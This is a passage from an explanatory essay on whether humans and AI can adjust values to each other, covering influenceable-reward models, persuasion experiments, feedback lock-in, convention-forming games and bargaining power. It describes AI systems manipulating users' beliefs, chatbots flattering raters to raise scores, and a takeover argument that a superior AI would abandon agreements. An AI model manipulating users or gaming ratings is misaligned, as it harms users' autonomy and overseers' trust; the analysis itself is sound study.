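Suppose the English-speaking colleague could design the other colleague, and created someone who loves meetings in English. The two would agree at once, but their agreement would not be evidence that the terms were fair. Developers are in roughly this position when they train an AI and then ask whether it accepts their terms.

Sekatskaya's account of agency suggests a reply. Nobody chooses their first values, since people get them from evolution and upbringing, so she requires only that later changes come from within. This would explain how an AI could come to own its values over a long history. It doesn't help with the values an AI has when training ends, because before training there was no personality for the developers to violate. Parents also shape their children, but they have much less control over the result, and they don't usually sign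 contracts with their children when they leave home.

The other people affected also have a complaint. If a company trains an AI to want what the company wants, and the AI then gains property and a say in the rules, the company has in effect gained a second representative, and copying the AI could give it thousands. A contract that seemed to be between humanity and machines might then be largely between one company and everyone else. People would have to agree on what values developers may give an AI before any bargain with it could be fair.

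## Do human values stay put while AI acts on them?

Developers can write an AI's values before it bargains with anyone, but an AI that talks with people every day may also gradually change what they want. Großmann uses the term "performative target shift" for cases where an AI system changes people's preferences or values and people then judge the system by the changed ones.

He adapted the name from "performative prediction", a machine-learning term for a prediction that changes what it predicts. Suppose a bank predicts that a borrower will default and charges a higher interest rate. The higher payments may then cause the default, making the bank's model look accurate. Großmann's own example is that people who deal with AI all the time may become more willing to let it act on its own. A system that made decisions without asking might then meet the standards of its first users' children,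 even though it had failed those of the first users and had not improved since.

Critics of alignment are not the only ones who worry that AI could change human values. McKinlay and colleagues found that harm to human values from contact with AI was among the main risks discussed in the papers they reviewed. If alignment means matching AI to human values, changes caused by AI are harder to handle than ordinary ones. When an AI can change the values it is supposed to follow, a continued match doesn't prove much.

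### Whose taste counts?

Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) modeled the problem in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*. Two of them, Russell and Anca Dragan, had worked on the original assistance game, in which a person's wants can't change.

The usual tool for such problems is a Markov decision process. At each step $t$ the world is in some state $s_t$, the AI takes an action $a_t$, the world moves to a new state, and one fixed reward function scores the step. Carroll and colleagues add the state of the person, $\theta_t$, which covers anything that affects how they judge what happens, including their preferences, beliefs and moods. The AI's action can change both, with probabilities

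$$T(s_{t+1}, \theta_{t+1} \mid s_t, \theta_t, a_t),$$

and every $\theta$ has its own reward function, $R_\theta$. A single step can therefore have several scores, one for each state the person might be in. If no way of acting is best by all of them, Carroll and colleagues call the situation "normatively ambiguous". They assume that everyone knows these reward functions and how the AI's actions change them. No real developer knows this, but the assumption shows that the difficulty doesn't come from ignorance.

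Suppose a music service has three days with a listener. It can play what she already likes, which is worth 6 a day to her. Or it can spend the first day playing songs that are worth nothing to her but lead her to prefer a kind of music the service is better at supplying.

| | Day 1 | Day 2 | Day 3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serve her present taste | 6 | 6 | 6 | 18 |
| Change her taste, scored by whatever taste she has that day | 0 | 10 | 10 | 20 |
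| Change her taste, scored by her old taste | 0 | 2 | 2 | 4 |

Changing her beats the alternative by 20 to 18 if we judge by her taste at the time, but loses by 4 to 18 if we judge by her old taste. Somebody has to decide which taste counts, and more information about her wouldn't help, because the table already contains everything she feels on each day under each plan.

The result also depends on how far ahead the service plans. If each day is scored by the taste she has that day, serving her for $T$ days yields $6T$ points and changing her yields $10(T-1)$, so changing her scores higher whenever $T$ is more than 2.5. A service that planned for two days would leave her taste alone, but one that planned for 30 would change it, because that yields 290 points instead of 180. Carroll and colleagues prove a more general version for a person with two possible states and no way back from the second.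 They show that a system that adds up rewards as people feel them will cause the change if it plans far enough ahead and the long-run average reward is higher after the change than it could ever be without it.

### Eight rules and their faults

Carroll and colleagues compare eight rules for choosing the judge. Applying them all to the listener requires also assuming that her taste would have stayed the same without the service, and that she would have got 4 a day from her own records.

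| Who or what judges | What the service does | General fault |
|---|---|---|
| Her taste at each moment | Changes her | Rewards making people easier to please |
| The taste she ends up with | Changes her | Ignores every objection she had on the way |
| The taste she started with | Serves her | Can hold people to wants they would have outgrown |
| The tastes she would have had without the AI | Serves her | Can't aim at anything better than her natural course, and may still influence her badly |
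| Her taste at each moment, with no departure from her natural course allowed | Serves her | May forbid nearly everything |
| Her immediate reaction only | Serves her | Overlooks slow harm, and still rewards quick tricks |
| One taste chosen as the correct one | Depends on the choice | Somebody has to choose, and the AI may still push her away from it |
| Every taste she could have, each of which must prefer the plan to having no AI | Serves her | Often allows nothing except doing nothing |

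Existing systems come closest to the rules that permit too much. Software that recommends posts or songs learns from clicks, which reflect what the user wants at that moment. In an example from Carroll and colleagues, such a system can show a man called Bob three conspiracy theories. He hates the first (−100), but it turns him into a believer, and he loves the next two (100 each). The total is 100, against 30 for leaving him alone, so the total favors showing him the theories. Training a chatbot on human ratings is more like judging by the preferences people end up with, because raters score an answer after reading it. Flattering raters or hiding information from them can therefore raise the score.

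Judging an AI by a person's starting values has odd results, even though it seems safe because the AI gains nothing by changing those values. Carroll and colleagues borrow a case from the philosopher Derek Parfit, about a man whose greatest ambition is to be a poet even if it makes him unhappy. An AI that served this ambition would push him into poetry and keep him there, although he would hate the life. They also imagine a therapy chatbot that learns on the first day what a patient wants. If the patient is attached to unhealthy habits of thought, the chatbot will encourage those habits.

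The same problem arises in education. Suppose the listener has a music teacher instead of the service, and the new taste is for string quartets, which she has always hoped to understand. With the same numbers, the lessons are worth 4 by her starting taste and the old songs 18, so the teacher should never teach her anything. This is plainly wrong if she asked for the lessons. One repair is to let her score the change as well as the music. If she puts 15 on becoming someone who enjoys quartets, the lessons total 19 by her starting taste and beat the old songs. Carroll and colleagues acknowledge that their model has no direct way to express such wishes about one's own wishes. The repair also works only for people who already have the wish, so it fails for a child who has never heard a quartet.

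The last rule in the table is the most careful. It forbids changing the listener's taste, because by her old taste the change yields 4, while her own records would have yielded 12. It allows influence that every version of a person would welcome. In Bob's case, though, the versions disagree so much that the rule forbids the AI from doing anything. Carroll and colleagues suggest that if a system can do nothing unambiguously good, its builders might ask whether to build it at all.

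Their most awkward example for anyone who wants a formula is Diana, who is lying tired on the sofa with her phone. An AI trainer can nudge her to exercise. She doesn't want the nudge, but once she has exercised she is glad of it and wants to be nudged in future. Most people would find this more acceptable than what happened to Bob, yet the two cases have identical numbers. A rule based only on those numbers would have to treat the cases alike, so it would either forbid nudging Diana or allow an AI to turn Bob into a conspiracy theorist.

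These toy cases show that each of the eight rules can fail, but not how often real systems face such choices. Carroll and colleagues are still cautiously optimistic, because people manage to help each other acceptably without a theory of changing selves. Teachers and friends do manage this, but a teacher influences a few dozen people at a time, and colleagues and parents can see what is going on. A chatbot may have the same conversation with millions of people in private.

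### Can a chatbot change someone's opinion?

All this matters mainly if AI systems affect what people think, and an early experiment suggested that they do. Jakesch and colleagues (2023), in *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, asked 1,506 Americans to write a short post on whether social media is good for society. A third of them wrote alone. The others had a writing assistant, based on GPT-3, that suggested how to continue their sentences. The researchers had secretly instructed it to favour one side.

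People with the favourable assistant were about twice as likely as those without one to argue in a given sentence that social media is good. Some of them may just have accepted suggestions to finish sooner, so the researchers also asked everyone for their own opinion afterwards. Social media is good for society, said 45 percent of those with the favourable assistant and 35 percent of those who had written alone. The effect size $d$, which is the difference between two group averages divided by the usual spread between individuals, was 0.22. The critical assistant had an effect of 0.19 in the other direction. With effects of about this size, the average person in the influenced group leans further toward the assistant's side than about 58 percent of the comparison group, compared with 50 percent if the assistant had no effect.

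Few people noticed that their assistant's suggestions were slanted. Even among those who disagreed with it, only 30 percent thought the suggestions were unbalanced. But the study measured opinions minutes after the writing, so nobody knows whether the effect lasted until the next day. Many people also have no firm view on the question the researchers asked.

Later work gives reasons to doubt that such results carry over to ordinary life. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (2026) reports a field experiment with the result in its title. In survey experiments, researchers choose the topic and pay people to discuss it. In ordinary use, few people bring up a particular political question, and a chatbot that keeps raising it unprompted may put them off. One-off experiments could also underestimate AI's influence, because a single conversation can't show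 what weeks of exposure would do. The field experiment tested repeated exposure and found that it had little effect.

Moral questions may be different. In *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*, Teng, Zhong and colleagues (2026) had 53 young adults in Hong Kong rate how immoral various acts were, such as a manager promoting a relative who performs badly, on a nine-point scale. Each participant then discussed four of the acts with a chatbot that secretly tried to change their ratings. It argued for leniency if the first rating was above 5 and for strictness if it was below 5. For four other acts, participants talked with a different chatbot about unrelated things.

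Among the 47 participants who came back two weeks later, the ratings that the chatbot had tried to lower fell from 7.5 to 7.0 after the conversation and were 6.8 at the follow-up. For 26 of them, the chatbot had also tried to raise some ratings, which rose from 3.2 to 4.4 after the conversation and were 4.7 at the follow-up. Ratings in the comparison cases hardly changed. Participants found the two chatbots equally likeable and convincing, which Teng and colleagues take as a sign that participants didn't notice the manipulation.

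The persistence is striking, but the study is small and has a design weakness. People who give an extreme rating once tend to give a milder one the next time, even without a chatbot in between, and this chatbot always argued for a milder rating. Teng and colleagues report that further analyses ruled out this tendency as the explanation, but having the chatbot argue in a randomly chosen direction would have been a better safeguard. The size of the reported effects also depends on how they are calculated. For shifts in particular directions, $d$ reached about 2, which is very large, but on a measure that combined both directions it was about 0.2 straight after the conversation and 0.4 two weeks later.

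### Opinions are not values

Despite its title, that experiment measured verdicts on particular acts, and someone can change a verdict without changing any value. A person who cares about fairness might judge the manager less harshly after hearing that the relative had been ill. Psychologists use "values" for broader goals that guide choices across many situations, such as security, achievement or concern for others. How a person ranks these goals is mostly what matters, since nearly everyone cares about all of them to some extent.

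*Deflecting the Value Compass* (Rahman, Sadek and Desai, 2026) measured values directly, and its chatbots weren't meant to persuade anyone. The study gave 200 American adults three real dilemmas in turn and asked them to write advice on each. In one, someone is offered a better job in another city, but their partner likes where they live now. 150 of the participants discussed the second dilemma with ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini, which had instructions to help them think without recommending anything. The other 50 read a fixed AI-written text that set out the same considerations. After each dilemma, everyone read short descriptions of people with various goals and rated how much each person resembled them.

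People who had talked with a chatbot shifted towards personal goals, mostly success and status, compared with those who had only read. The effect size was between 0.37 and 0.51 depending on the chatbot, about twice that of the slanted writing assistants. The effect was gone a few minutes later, when everyone faced the next dilemma without AI. People rated their own success higher, so their concern for others fell relative to it, but they didn't report caring much less about others.

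All three chatbots moved people in the same direction, but this didn't make their rankings of values more alike, just as people who all take one step north end up no closer together. The conversations took nearly four minutes longer than the reading, so extra thinking time may explain part of the shift.

A shift that lasts ten minutes is probably harmless for most purposes, but people decide by whichever values are uppermost at the time. Someone who accepts the job during those ten minutes may spend years in the other city, among new colleagues, and end up with different values as a result.

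Values can also move for longer. Rahman and colleagues cite a review of 25 experiments in which researchers deliberately shifted people's stated priorities by small to medium amounts, and one half-hour exercise that still had an effect four weeks later. For AI, how long such effects last probably matters more than how large they are at first. Suppose each month of use shifts a value by an amount $b$, and a fraction $r$ of whatever has built up survives into the next month. The total then approaches

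$$\frac{b}{1-r}.$$

If AI pushes a person's values by 0.05 each month and a fraction $r$ of the accumulated shift survives to the next month, the total stays at 0.05 when $r$ is 0, but approaches 0.5 when $r$ is 0.9 and 5 when $r$ is 0.99. The shift that Rahman and colleagues found vanished within minutes, while the change in moral verdicts that Teng and colleagues found lasted at least two weeks. No one has measured $r$ for people's values over months of ordinary AI use.

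In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) used AI classifiers to search 1.5 million conversations with Claude, from one week in December 2025, for signs that a conversation had distorted someone's beliefs, actions or value judgments. Two of the four authors worked at Anthropic, which makes Claude. The study found signs of distorted beliefs in about one conversation in 2,000, for instance where a user had adopted a conspiracy theory and acted on it. It found signs of distorted actions in about one in 5,500, for instance where users sent messages that Claude had drafted and later wrote "it wasn't me". It found no cases of distorted value judgments.

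This is weak evidence that such cases don't occur. The classifiers relied on signs such as regret, and someone whose values have really changed, like Bob the conspiracy theorist, has no reason to regret it. The researchers also looked at one conversation at a time, so they would have missed any change that took months. Sharma and colleagues say their figures are probably a lower bound. They also found that users gave higher ratings to conversations in which the AI had more potential to distort their judgment, so user approval is a poor safeguard.

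### When the AI learns from people it has influenced

These studies look at influence in one direction, from the AI to a person. Developers also train new models on what people write and prefer, and older models may already have influenced both. *The Lock-in Hypothesis* (Qiu, He and colleagues, 2025) argues that this loop could entrench the views people already hold until the alternatives disappear.

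In their model, $N-1$ people and one AI all try to estimate some quantity. Every person collects evidence privately and also listens to the AI, giving its view a weight of $\lambda_2$. The AI collects evidence too, and gives each person's view a weight of $\lambda_1$. People treat what the AI tells them as independent information, although part of it is their own opinion coming back. So they count the same evidence twice, the AI learns from their inflated confidence, and the cycle repeats. Each round trip multiplies the recycled confidence by

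$$(N-1)\lambda_1\lambda_2.$$

If this product is below 1, the echo dies away and new evidence eventually determines what the group believes. If it is above 1, the echo grows exponentially while new evidence arrives at a steady rate, so the group becomes certain of whatever the early evidence suggested, which will almost surely be wrong. With 100 people, weights of 0.09 give 100 × 0.09 × 0.09 = 0.81, and weights of 0.11 give 100 × 0.11 × 0.11 = 1.21. Very slight trust is therefore enough to cause this false certainty, although people may trust an AI's summary less when it draws on a larger crowd.

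The model is about facts, which have right answers. Values may not, but the mechanism would work the same way, and people could become surer of what they already valued just because they heard it repeated. Their values would then look constant in a survey *because* of the AI.

The evidence that this is happening is mixed. Qiu and colleagues studied about 838,000 conversations with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 over a year, on a site that recorded them with permission to share, and measured how varied the moral, political and religious ideas in users' messages were. Variety fell over time in messages to GPT-4 but rose in messages to GPT-3.5. It turned downwards at each of the three dates when the site switched to an updated model, as the hypothesis predicts, but some other measures of variety gave unclear results. When they followed the most active users individually, all six measures pointed towards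 less variety after updates, but only two of these results were statistically significant. Qiu and colleagues call the evidence preliminary and say they aren't sure why the drops occurred. People may also have used the newer models for different tasks, and what people type into a chatbot is only a rough guide to what they value.

### The trouble for mutual adjustment

There is fairly strong evidence so far that AI can shift people's opinions, at least for a short time, when somebody designs it to. The evidence that it can cause lasting changes in values is much weaker. So the assumption that the target is independent of the AI is least safe near the top of Gabriel's list, where an AI follows what people say they want or what they choose. The assumption may still hold for people's deeper values, though nobody has shown that it does.

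Critics of matching can fairly cite this as support, but it also makes one problem with mutual adjustment more urgent, which is that it has no standard of its own for judging a change in values. On day three, the music service and the listener whose taste it changed suit each other better than ever, and so do Bob and the software that feeds him conspiracy theories. An advocate of mutual adjustment who objects to either result needs some test other than how well the person and the software suit each other.

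Defenders of matching can at least object by pointing to the taste the listener started with. But if they object to every change from that taste, they also rule out the string quartets. Both sides therefore need a way to tell acceptable influence from manipulation, and neither side's preferred word provides one.

### Telling growth from manipulation

Nora Ammann calls this "the problem of legitimate value change" in a paper that Carroll and colleagues cite. People's values should be able to develop, and other people have always helped them develop. The problem is deciding which kinds of help are legitimate when an AI provides them.

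One approach compares people with what they would have become without the AI. This defines influence clearly but doesn't distinguish bad influence from good, since a good teacher also changes the course of a life. The comparison also becomes harder to make as AI spreads, because nobody can observe how someone who has used chatbots since the age of six would have turned out without them.

Another approach is to judge an influence by whether people approve of it. Approval beforehand is better than approval afterwards, which means little if the influence produced it, and would justify teaching the listener about quartets at her request. But people can't describe in advance everything they might be glad to learn, and like Yudkowsky's Americans of 1800, they may reject beforehand what later counts as moral progress.

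Sharma and colleagues look at how the change happens. They think people have to discover their own values, and that an AI goes wrong when it substitutes its judgment for the user's. They classify an AI as harmless if it offers several perspectives and helps someone work out what matters to them. The danger grows as the AI becomes the arbiter of right and wrong, and is greatest for a user who says "I only trust your ethical guidance". This distinguishes a tutor from a guru quite well. It would also explain why Diana's nudge seems better than what happened to Bob, if she can see what the trainer is doing and switch it off.

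It doesn't address unintended influence, though. The chatbots in Rahman and colleagues' experiment offered considerations and left the decision to the user, almost exactly as Sharma and colleagues recommend, and people's priorities still shifted. A brief shift of that kind may be no worse than what happens in any conversation with a friend. But if it lasted and went the same way in a billion people, it would be a poor defence to say that the AI only asked questions.

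A more practical test would be to tell people exactly how a system influenced them, let them hear the best arguments on the other side, and see whether they keep the new view. Someone who came to love quartets through lessons can learn everything about the teacher's methods and still love quartets, but someone who became more lenient after talking to a chatbot might reconsider on learning that it had secret orders to argue for leniency. The test would miss some manipulation, because some people hold on to a manipulated belief after learning where it came from, but it could identify changes that depend on concealment.

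A long randomised trial could settle much of the factual dispute. Qiu and colleagues suggest that AI companies are well placed to run one, and that outsiders could use a browser extension that alters a chatbot's answers. Researchers might assign people to assistants with different leanings, or to none, for a year. They would measure factual beliefs, opinions and values separately at the start, during the year and some months after it ended. Defenders of matching could keep deeper values as a target that AI leaves more or less alone if only opinions moved, but not if values moved in the direction each assistant leaned and stayed there. The trial would still miss changes that reach everyone, such as a new norm that spreads from users to non-users, because the comparison group would change too.

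The researchers could also ask participants, before the trial and again at the end, which changes in themselves they would welcome. If the answers agree, there is little left to argue about. But if people object to a change at the start and approve of it at the end, that would be a real case of the listener's problem, and the trial's data couldn't show which answer should count.

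## Do people and today's AI systems adjust to each other?

An AI can change someone's opinions without the two getting better at working together. Mutual adjustment requires both sides to adapt, and agreeing on terms requires both to understand them the same way. Researchers have tested whether a person and an AI can settle on what to call something, which is a very basic version of this ability.

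In the usual test, one player, the director, describes a picture, and the other, the matcher, has to pick it out of a set. The pictures are often tangrams, figures made of triangles and other simple shapes, and they have no ordinary names. Two people typically start with something like "the one on one leg with an arm stretched out behind" and a few rounds later say "the ice skater". The short name is a convention only between those two, and a newcomer might not follow it. Both players want the matcher to choose correctly, just as both drivers on the narrow road want to pass safely, so a bad score can't come from conflicting aims.

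### Two people, two machines, or one of each

In *LLMs and people both learn to form conventions*, Jones, Lombardi and colleagues (2026) compared pairs of people, pairs of AI systems and mixed pairs. Each pair played 50 rounds, in which the same ten figures came up five times each. The players swapped roles after each round, and both saw the right answer and the matcher's choice. The AI was GPT-5, as OpenAI offered it in October 2025, and it received the same instructions as the human players. The team kept data from 109 students, who did not know whether their partner was a person.

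The team also measured how much of its earlier wording a pair reused for the same figure:

$$\text{overlap} = \frac{\text{words in both descriptions}}{\text{different words in either description}}$$

If "the tall dancer kicking" becomes "the dancer", the two descriptions have two words in common out of four, which gives 0.5.

| Pair | Correct choices, first to last ten rounds | Words per description | Overlap |
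|---|---|---|---|
| Two people | 81 to 93 percent | 20 to 6 | 0.23 to 0.43 |
| Two copies of GPT-5 | 56 to 99 percent | 58 to 56 | About twice the human figure by the end |
| One of each | 54 to about 70 percent | About 30 at the end | 0.23 to 0.30 |

The mixed pairs did better than guessing, which would be right 10 percent of the time, so they did communicate. But after 50 rounds they were still doing worse than pairs of people did in their first ten.

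People and GPT-5 described the figures differently. When people worked with each other, 68 percent of descriptions were pure analogies, such as "the ice skater". When copies of GPT-5 worked together, only 5 percent were pure analogies, and the rest mostly listed shapes and angles. When GPT-5 directed a human matcher, the success of a description made no clear difference to how closely GPT-5 stuck to it. In every other combination, directors stuck more closely to descriptions that had worked than to ones that had failed.

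The human players wrote longer messages to GPT-5 than to each other. *A model of rational interlocutors* (Wu and Cai, 2026) reviews many experiments in which speakers put more effort into communicating with partners they think are less competent with language, including children, foreigners and computers. The extra effort is considerate, but a pair that always uses full descriptions has little reason to develop short ones.

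A second experiment tested whether the problem was only one of style. The team told GPT-5 to use analogies, keep its descriptions very short and shorten them as the game went on. They refined these instructions until its descriptions looked human, then ran the game with 142 players. Messages in mixed pairs became as short as those between people, and GPT-5 stuck with descriptions that had worked. About 59 percent of its partners thought it was a person, compared with 12 percent under the ordinary instructions. Accuracy improved somewhat but stayed well below that of human pairs, and the overlap in wording did not clearly increase. But two copies of GPT-5 with the new instructions became brief, accurate and consistent with each other.

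Jones and colleagues conclude that partners need shared "interpretative biases", meaning a similar sense of what a figure looks like and which details matter. Two copies of a model could get these from their common training. On this view, the ability to form conventions belongs to the pair, not to either partner alone. The explanation fits the results, but the team inferred it by ruling out length and style and did not test it directly.

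### Why AI pairs failed in another study

*LVLMs and Humans Ground Differently in Referential Communication* (Zeng, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports a different result for AI pairs. (This is not the Zeng who proposed that humans and AI shape values together.) Pairs of players matched photographs of 12 baskets over four rounds. One player was the director throughout, and the two could chat as much as they liked. The model was GPT-5.2, set to answer without reasoning first.

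The 32 pairs of people improved from 80 percent correct to over 90 percent. One pair ended up calling a basket "scary rodent". The AI pairs fell from 92 percent to 77 percent. When an AI described baskets to a person, accuracy began at about 85 percent and dropped by roughly 15 points a round. Some of these people asked the AI to clarify, then seemed to give up. When a person described baskets to an AI, the pairs used more words than any other kind of pair and did not improve.

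Part of the drop occurred because the AI directors sometimes described the baskets in the wrong order in later rounds. A matcher could then understand a description perfectly and still put the basket in the wrong place, so this part of the drop had little to do with naming.

Members of the two teams then ran a joint experiment to find out why their results differed. *Implicit vs. Explicit Prompting Strategies for LVLMs in Referential Communication* (Zeng, Paige and colleagues, 2026) used the baskets again, with pairs of GPT-5.2 and pairs of the newer GPT-5.5. Half the pairs got a general instruction to be informative but concise, and the other half got blunt orders to shorten their descriptions from round to round. Under the general instruction, GPT-5.5 pairs used about 710 words a round and GPT-5.2 pairs about 1,250. The blunt orders cut these totals by 76 and 63 percent respectively. By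 the fifth round, GPT-5.5 needed fewer than three words a basket and still got 97.5 percent right.

The models could be brief, but they did not infer from "be concise" that a partner who already knows a basket needs fewer words. Zeng, Paige and colleagues attribute the conflict between the earlier studies to the prompts. That explains message length better than accuracy, which was high under both prompts in the joint experiment. Memory may explain some of the remaining conflict. In the first basket study, the AI could reread earlier conversations but could not see the pictures from earlier rounds, which were available in the joint experiment. Reasoning may also matter, since GPT-5.2 pairs finished with 92 to 100 percent accuracy in a few extra games where they could reason before answering.

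In other extra games, Zeng, Li and colleagues paired GPT-5.2 with Google's Gemini 3 Pro and with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5. These pairs generally did worse than two copies of GPT-5.2, as one would expect if partners need to share biases to do well. But the researchers ran each combination at most twice, so this is only a hint.

It is also unclear whether AI pairs that succeed adjust to each other. *Aligned but Not Partner-Specific* (Wang, Mishra and colleagues, 2026) compared the words shared by real partners with those shared by strangers, meaning players from different pairs who had described the same figure at a similar stage. Human partners were far more likely than strangers to use the same terms. With GPT-5, about 98 percent of messages contained a shared term, whether the players were partners or strangers. Its messages were about 59 words long, compared with 7 for people, so almost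 any two of them would have a term in common.

High overlap between AI systems is therefore poor evidence that they have adapted to each other, though they may still do so. The AI pairs in the 50-round game began at 56 percent and reached 99, which a vocabulary shared from the start can't explain.

GPT-5 dates from 2025, and models have improved a lot since then. The repeat with GPT-5.5 had no human players, so it can't show whether human-AI pairs now do better.

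### Good aims are not enough

Judging by its behaviour, GPT-5 was trying to help its partners. It could pass Christiano's test of intent alignment, which sets aside lack of skill, even though its pair chose the wrong figure three times in ten. Coordinating with someone thus takes an ability separate from the willingness to help them, and training a model to be more willing may not supply it.

The same gap appears in joint work. In *A Benchmark to Assess Common Ground in Human-AI Collaboration* (Poelitz, Doshi-Velez and Lindley, 2026), 40 people solved puzzles with GPT-4.1, an older model. One partner saw the finished pattern and the other had the pieces. The same pieces came back in four successive puzzles, so pairs that had agreed on names for them should have made fewer mistakes later on, but the pairs did not improve. People were also more likely to adopt the AI's names for pieces than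 the AI was to adopt theirs.

We can learn little about values from these results, which are about words and pictures. Two friends can share a hundred private names for things and still disagree about politics. A change in values may also matter more, since calling a figure "the dancer" does nobody any harm, but coming to care less about privacy might.

The results matter more when people and AI systems agree on rules. Suppose the pianist's building has an AI manager, and everyone accepts the rule "no loud music after ten". If the residents take "loud" to mean loud enough to wake a baby and the AI takes it to mean above a certain number of decibels, they understand the rule differently, and the agreement can fail even if nobody cheats.

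### Who picks up whose words?

Ordinary conversations give a different picture from the games, because there the AI seems to do most of the adapting. Blevins (2026), in *Accommodation Goes Both Ways*, studied conversations with ChatGPT in eight languages, from a public collection called WildChat. For each word, the study calculated

$$P(\text{reply uses it} \mid \text{previous message used it}) - P(\text{reply uses it}).$$

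One score for how readily people and chatbots pick up each other's words is how much more often a word appears in replies to messages containing it than in all replies. If "car" appears in 5 percent of all replies but 49 percent of replies to messages containing "car", the score is 0.44. ChatGPT averaged about 0.44 for common nouns in English. Its users scored 0.14, close to the 0.10 to 0.13 that people scored with each other in two other collections of conversations. People seem to pick up a chatbot's words about as readily as another person's, while ChatGPT picks up its users' words about three times as readily as they pick up its words.

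Within a conversation, ChatGPT adjusts more than the person does, which complicates the earlier worry that people would have to do most of the adjusting. But the underlying model doesn't change when the conversation ends, whereas the person may keep using some of ChatGPT's words.

In *Empirical Evidence of Large Language Model's Influence on Human Spoken Communication* (2024, since expanded), Yakura, Lopez-Lopez and colleagues tested whether 496 people would pick up a chatbot's word choices. Each person played a picture game with a chatbot that had secret instructions to prefer one of two synonyms, such as "mug" over "cup". When describing the pictures aloud, people used the chatbot's word 61 percent of the time and the other word 17 percent. After three minutes of unrelated puzzles, they described new pictures with no chatbot present and still used the chatbot's word 58 percent of the time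 and the other 23 percent. Only 3 percent had noticed anything odd about the chatbot's vocabulary.

The experiment can't show whether the habit lasts for weeks, so the team also looked in unscripted podcasts for words that ChatGPT uses unusually often. To estimate how often people would have said each word without ChatGPT, they combined data on other words to match its trend before ChatGPT's release. In science and technology podcasts, use of "delve" rose to about 44 percent above the estimate in the second year after the release, then fell and ended up 15 percent below it. By then "delve" had become a well-known sign of AI writing, and OpenAI's newer models used it less. Use of other words, such as "meticulous" and "boast", remained elevated.

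*Model Misalignment and Language Change* (2025) also found a moderate rise in such words in unscripted speech, but cautioned that nobody can observe how people would have talked without AI. The constructed comparison is a reasonable way to estimate this, but it is only as good as the assumption that, without AI, the use of these words would have kept changing in parallel with the use of the comparison words.

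The fate of "delve" suggests that people can copy a machine's habits less once they notice them, but most of the experiment's participants noticed nothing. Knoeferle, Möller and colleagues (2025), in *How desirable is alignment between LLMs and linguistically diverse human users?*, worry that people of different ages and language backgrounds could drift towards one AI style and lose some of their variety. They also see benefits when a system adapts to its users, for instance to older people who have trouble with unfamiliar words. There is a fairly good case, at least in language, for having the machine do most of the adapting.

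### When politeness goes with less similarity

Sharing words is only a small part of cooperating. Mitiaeva and Xiao (2026), in *Talking Past the Machine*, tried to measure more of it in 15,881 conversations between people and ChatGPT and 10,784 between people. They scored each message and the reply to it from 0 to 1 on four kinds of similarity and took the average:

$$A = \frac{\text{vocabulary} + \text{grammar words} + \text{politeness markers} + \text{emotional tone}}{4}$$

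Replies grew less similar early on in both collections. Between people the score then settled, but with ChatGPT it kept falling.

When a person softened a message to another person with hedges, thanks or apologies, the next message tended to be more similar, but it tended to be less similar when ChatGPT did the softening. Moral language about purity and degradation tended to be followed by less similarity between people and more with ChatGPT. In both settings, messages that left the other party room to decide, such as "Should I call someone for you?", tended to be followed by more similar ones.

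Mitiaeva and Xiao conclude that ChatGPT reproduces the signs of cooperation without the mutual adaptation behind them, but their data could have simpler explanations. ChatGPT often apologises after a user has pointed out a mistake. If the user then tries a different request, the next message will look less similar, but not because of the apology. The two collections also contain different kinds of conversation. The human pairs were equals chatting about articles given to them by the researchers who built the collection, while ChatGPT's users mostly wanted something done.

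Similarity is a doubtful measure of cooperation. A calm answer to a panicking user scores badly on emotional tone but may be what the user needs. Long answers can also lower the vocabulary score. If a ten-word question gets an answer containing 200 different words, the score can't exceed 10/200, or 0.05, even if the answer repeats the whole question. Mitiaeva and Xiao report that controlling for length did not change the direction of their main results, so the reversals may be real. To learn what causes them, researchers would have to vary ChatGPT's politeness at random and observe what users do next.

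### Bringing hidden differences into the open

If people and AI systems see things differently, it might help to show them where. *Alignment Games* (Subramonyam, Agrawala and Follmer, 2025) proposes a way to do this while they work together. In its example, a client asks for a poster to be "more visually appealing for a five-year-old". The client has in mind bold shapes and very little text, but the AI produces bright colours and cartoons. Both are sensible readings of the request. The client may then ask for something "less childish", and the AI could respond by removing the colours and leaving all the text.

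Under the proposed method, the AI would first list the features it associates with "appealing", such as colour, lettering and imagery. The client could add a missing feature, such as the amount of text, or rank readability above novelty. The client could also reframe the task by asking for something more like a children's museum than a birthday party. The AI would then revise its list and the poster, and it and the client would repeat these steps until their remaining differences over what appeals to children no longer mattered for the job.

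This proposal goes further than assistance games, in which the AI asks clarifying questions about a goal the person is assumed to have already. Here either the AI or the client may revise their interpretation, or both may arrive at one that neither started with. That makes it one of the more concrete proposals for mutual adjustment, though the AI's list, like a clarifying question, may give the client preferences they didn't have before.

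Subramonyam and colleagues illustrate the method by reinterpreting problems that users had with three existing systems, but do not test whether it would have solved them. They also say that the list need not reflect how the model works inside, so a client could correct the list without correcting whatever produced the cartoons. The basket game would be a good place to try the method, because its mixed pairs failed even though players could ask each other anything. A short list of what the AI was looking at in each basket might have helped the human players, or it might only have given them more to read.

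## Does coordination last when AI is far more powerful?

People and an AI system may understand a rule exactly the same way, but one of them may still break it. In the pianist's building, the ban on playing after ten works partly because the landlord would act on a complaint. If the pianist buys the building, the neighbour has nobody to complain to, and quiet nights then depend on the pianist's goodwill.

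The main objection to coordination as a long-term answer is that it may not last once AI is far more capable than people. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Yudkowsky and Soares argue that such an AI would have no lasting use for people as workers or trading partners, and would have other uses for the land, energy and materials they live on. It would keep to the terms, however good, only as long as it needed to. Mutual adjustment has the same weakness, since a party that doesn't need the other has no reason to go on adjusting.

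### What each side gets without a deal

A small calculation shows how power affects terms. Suppose an AI and humanity have 10 units of something valuable to divide. Let $d_A$ be the AI's outside option (what it gets without a deal) and $d_H$ be people's. A deal creates a gain of $10 - d_A - d_H$. If the two sides split that gain equally, the AI gets

$$d_A + \frac{10 - d_A - d_H}{2}.$$

| AI's outside option | People's outside option | Gain from a deal | AI gets | People get |
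|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 4 | 2 | 5 | 5 |
| 9 | 0 | 1 | 9.5 | 0.5 |
| 10 | 0 | 0 | 10 | 0 |

A small share need not make people poor. If AI raised the total from 10 to 1,000 and the outside options were 990 for the AI and 0 for people, people would get 5, as much as in the top row, though it would be only half a percent of the world's wealth. Yudkowsky and Soares worry about the bottom row, where the AI can take everything and people can't offer it anything better.

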